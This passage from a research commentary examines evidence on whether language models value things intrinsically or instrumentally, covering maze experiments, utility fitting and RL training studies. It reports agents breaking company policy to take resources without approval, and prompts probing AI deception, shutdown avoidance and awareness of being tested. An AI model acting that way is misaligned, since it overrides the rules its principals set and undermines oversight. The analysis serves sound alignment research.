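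It is also unclear how much the utilities influence what models do. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but in up to 40% of answers the model chose something it had apparently ranked lower. The answers also had no consequences.

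### When "no preference" is an option

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate indifference. In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o seemed to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o's comparisons of lives in different countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair of countries when a five-point scale labeled it "No preference". A ranking of countries appeared on a four-point scale without a midpoint.

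Other models also use neutral answers when they can. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked what they preferred. These replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers, depending on the model. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether one would rather have a key or a rope, because each is useful for different things, so it doesn't mean indifference. We would expect this answer about something with only instrumental value, but a forced choice doesn't allow it.

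Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They treated such answers as indifference by averaging the two orders, which gives each option a 50% preference, and utilities fitted to the averages predicted the models' choices better. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version also changed little across seven languages, or when the researchers relabelled the options, added typing errors, or placed long extracts of software text before the question.

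So the ranking of countries is probably not random noise. It may be a preference that GPT-4o has learned not to express when it can avoid the question. It may also be a slight but consistent way of breaking ties. The exchange rate of ten to one seems too large for a tie-break, but it depends on how the researchers calculated it. They fitted a curve for each country $X$,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

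where $N$ is the number of lives. If two countries have the same $a$, a rate of ten to one means that their $b$ values differ by $a \ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. For a model that responds strongly to the number of lives, this is a large difference. For a model that hardly distinguishes one life from ten, $a$ is close to 0, and a trivial difference between countries produces the same exchange rate.

### A key that opens nothing

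In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model pursues a means that has become useless. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights, mazes drawn in text symbols and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole maze and chose one step at a time.

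In one maze, the agent needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. In another, the researchers left the key in place but removed the door. A third had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared it with the same maze without a key. They ran each version about 100 times.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Moves that were optimal | Picked up the key |
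|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two equal paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The agent handled the key almost perfectly when it needed it. When there was no door, it usually ignored the key but still collected it in 17% of runs. Only about 2.8% of moves were not optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. In an open maze, though, perhaps half of all random moves would bring the agent closer to any given object.

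Of the two equal paths, the agent took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. If it would otherwise have split its runs evenly, a share that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% is much weaker evidence, because the difference of about 4 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 6. Arghal and colleagues did not report a significance test for the drop.

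They suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that it didn't always suppress this association when the task made keys useless. If so, the key has something like a cached value for the model. This behavior resembles that of the agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open, except that nobody had trained GPT-OSS-20B on these mazes.

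A simpler explanation is that the model misread the instructions. The prompt for these mazes explained how keys and doors work, showed an example maze with both, and stated under the word "Important" that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. The next sentence said that this applied if a door blocked the path. A model that missed this condition could conclude that it always needed the key. It would then value the key as a means, because of a false belief about the maze.

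Small changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

| Change | Prediction if keys have a cached value | Prediction if the model misreads the task |
|---|---|---|
| Call the key a "token" but keep its function | The attraction weakens | The attraction remains |
| Remove the instructions about doors | The attraction remains | The attraction disappears |
| State that this maze has no doors | Some attraction remains | The attraction disappears |

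Arghal and colleagues didn't run these comparisons, so their results fit either explanation or a mixture of the two. The results give little support to a third explanation, that the model values keys intrinsically. An agent that consistently wanted keys enough to take a few extra steps would have collected the useless key far more often than 17% of the time.

### Maps and plans inside the model

An agent may also take a bad step because it has misjudged where things are. To find out what GPT-OSS-20B represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its internal activity just before and just after it reasoned about a move. They trained a small neural network to predict from this activity and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They then used its predictions for every square to draw the map that the activity seemed to contain.

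The maps were right about roughly 70% of squares. On mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe reached 39.1%, compared with 75.7% for the network, so the information wasn't stored in a simple form. The maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even in the largest mazes, the most likely position for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

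The researchers then compared the agent's mistakes with the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of interest in the goal. Overall, however, the agent's moves fit the real maze better than the decoded map. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right in the real maze, depending on the maze's size. The decoded map is therefore an imperfect copy of whatever the model used to choose its moves.

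They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best version of the decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Longer sequences were predicted more accurately before reasoning, when the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat because agents in mazes often continue in the same direction. Still, the results suggest that the model's activity contained a rough route before reasoning and more information about the next move afterwards.

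Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by moving the agent or the goal in a maze, recording the model's internal activity on the altered maze, and inserting that activity into a run on the original. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers at once could change the move, but this is close to giving the model a different maze. The evidence that these maps and plans guide the model is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban network, whose behaviour researchers could steer by altering its plans.

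These maps and plans all came from mazes with a single goal and no key. They show that the model represents where the goal is and roughly how it will get there, but they don't show why a useless key attracts it.

### Agents that break a policy to finish a task

In the mazes, collecting a useless key wasted only a few steps. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office tasks, on a simulated computer, in which a useful means could conflict with a rule. In one task, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits. The official solution is to reduce the team's usage, ask for an extension and record the decision, but the agent could also take credits from another team without the required approval.

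Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. None of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, so these rates could be quite different with another set of tasks.

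We can work out the count for each condition from the published totals and differences:

| Condition | Policy on the shortcut | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Forbidden | 4 |
| Agent under observation | Forbidden | 6 |
| Success described as critical | Forbidden | 4 |
| Critical, with existential stakes | Forbidden | 3 |
| Official route blocked | Forbidden | 37 |
| Unclear policy | Vague | 14 |
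| Shortcut useful | Permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut useless | Permitted | 1 |

The overall rate of 5.1% includes runs in which the shortcut broke no clear rule. In the five conditions where the policy forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 54 of 1,050 runs, also 5.1%. Most of those cases occurred when the official route was blocked. When that route was open, agents broke the policy in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%.

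The two conditions in which the policy permitted the shortcut are the most informative about instrumental value. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This comparison resembles outcome devaluation, except that the researchers removed the action's effect on the task instead of the value of the result. An agent that liked moving credits for its own sake, or did it from habit, would have continued. These agents almost always stopped, so they seem to have used the shortcut to finish the task.

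The usefulness of the shortcut also helps explain why the stated stakes made no visible difference. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to an agent and breaking the policy has a utility of −6. If the official route works 96% of the time, the shortcut adds only 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so the agent follows the policy. Doubling the importance of the task raises this gain to 0.8, still far below 6. If the official route is blocked, the gain is the full 10, and the agent takes the shortcut. In the experiment, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open, so even very high stakes gave them little reason to break the policy.

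Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only when the official route was open. High stakes might matter much more when the agent cannot succeed by that route. With only three or four cases per condition, the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

Even when the official route was blocked, agents avoided the shortcut in 82% of runs, usually leaving the task unfinished. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the route blocked. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agents of the policy, stating the boundary clearly in the prompt, and letting them complete the task by reporting the obstacle. With the reporting option, 14 of the 18 runs ended with an accepted report. This option lowered the shortcut's instrumental value because the shortcut was no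 longer the only way to succeed.

The run records support the same interpretation. Three language models reviewed the 86 cases and judged that 83 were genuine attempts to advance the task. The other three may be scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it connected the shortcut to the task in its own messages. Nobody has compared these judgements with those of human reviewers.

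These results do not show that the agents had goals of their own. The user had asked the agents to finish a task and a policy specified how, so an agent that put the user's request above the policy was still trying to do what the user had asked. Some tasks involved keeping a machine running or acquiring resources, which are standard examples of convergent instrumental values, but in each case these served the assigned task. The researchers found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

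### Whether training on correct answers makes it worse

Reinforcement learning might strengthen such tendencies, because it rewards a model for results and the same means are useful for many goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released versions from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

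The researchers gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 prompts. Each prompt described a situation in which an AI might deceive people, avoid shutdown, copy itself or do something similar. GPT-4o then scored each response for such behaviour.

| Version of the model | Responses showing the behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
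| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose before reinforcement learning began, peaked early in that stage, and then fell well below its starting point. Between the first and last versions, 13 prompts stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02 under a sign test. The rate also fell in a larger model with 32 billion parameters, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. The researchers tested only those two versions of the larger model, so it is not known whether its rate also rose early.

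The rise and fall in these percentages rests almost entirely on GPT-4o's judgments. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of them on average. At the peak they agreed on 55.3%, little more than the 50% or so expected by chance if one judge flags about half the responses. At the start, GPT-4o flagged 25.0% of responses and the two judges agreed on 75.0%. At the end, it flagged 11.8% and they agreed on 88.2%. In both cases, the agreement equals the share of responses GPT-4o did not flag, and the average difference between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score. We would get these numbers if Gemini had given every response a score of 0, either because it saw no such behaviour or because of a fault in the scoring.

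The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions reasoned longer, more of their responses may have hit the limit before they reached a plan, which would lower the rate without any change in what the model would do.

Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence about agents that learn in an open environment. A program that checks a maths answer gives no extra reward for money, copies or continued operation, so these things have no instrumental value during training. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek such things when they help. To test this, researchers would have to train models on tasks in which acquiring resources raises the reward. The prompts also measured what the model wrote about imaginary situations, and a model can stop writing about deception without becoming less likely to deceive.

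### What each kind of evidence can establish

An observer can use an agent's choices to estimate how much it will give up for something, but the same estimate often fits several explanations. Suppose an agent goes up to two steps out of its way for a key. It may value having a key for its own sake, as much as it values saving two steps. It may have stored that value in situations where keys were useful. Or it may expect the key to save two steps on average, because it thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden door would otherwise make it walk 20 extra steps (0.1 × 20 = 2).

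Changing what the agent believes can rule out some of these explanations. If it leaves the key once it learns that there are no doors, it valued the key as a means. The permitted shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* provide this kind of evidence. An agent that still takes the key may value it intrinsically, but it may also rely on a cached value, have misunderstood the news, or know of a use that the observer has missed. Behaviour can therefore give good evidence of instrumental value but only weak evidence of intrinsic value.

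Behaviour also depends on both values and ability. Arghal and colleagues found that even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model than the one they studied, retraced its steps needlessly when part of a maze was hidden. An observer who inferred its goals from those steps would have wrongly concluded that it preferred to retrace them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such recognition in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

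Internal activity can help with the problem of ability, because it may show that an agent took a wrong turn after misjudging where the goal was. It doesn't automatically separate intrinsic from instrumental value. The probes in *Utility Engineering* estimate one number for an outcome such as receiving \$500,000, and that number would include the value of whatever the money could buy. To separate the two, researchers would need to find activity that changes when the money becomes useless, and then show that altering this activity changes the model's choice.

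Training experiments show what strengthens or weakens a tendency. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open questions on which it named its top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The training changed the model's stated preferences, but it could have done so by changing what the model values, what it believes the options lead to, or which answers it has learned to give. The fall in the OLMo-3 scores has the same three possible explanations.

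Researchers could combine these methods in one experiment. They could train a model in mazes where keys open doors, find the internal activity that predicts how far it will go for a key, and confirm that altering this activity changes its choices. They could then tell the model that there are no more doors. If the activity fell at once and the model ignored the keys, the model had valued them as means. If the activity fell only after many mazes with useless keys, the model had relied on a cached value. If the activity and the choices never changed, even though the model could correctly explain that the keys opened nothing, this would be much stronger evidence of intrinsic value than the choices alone.
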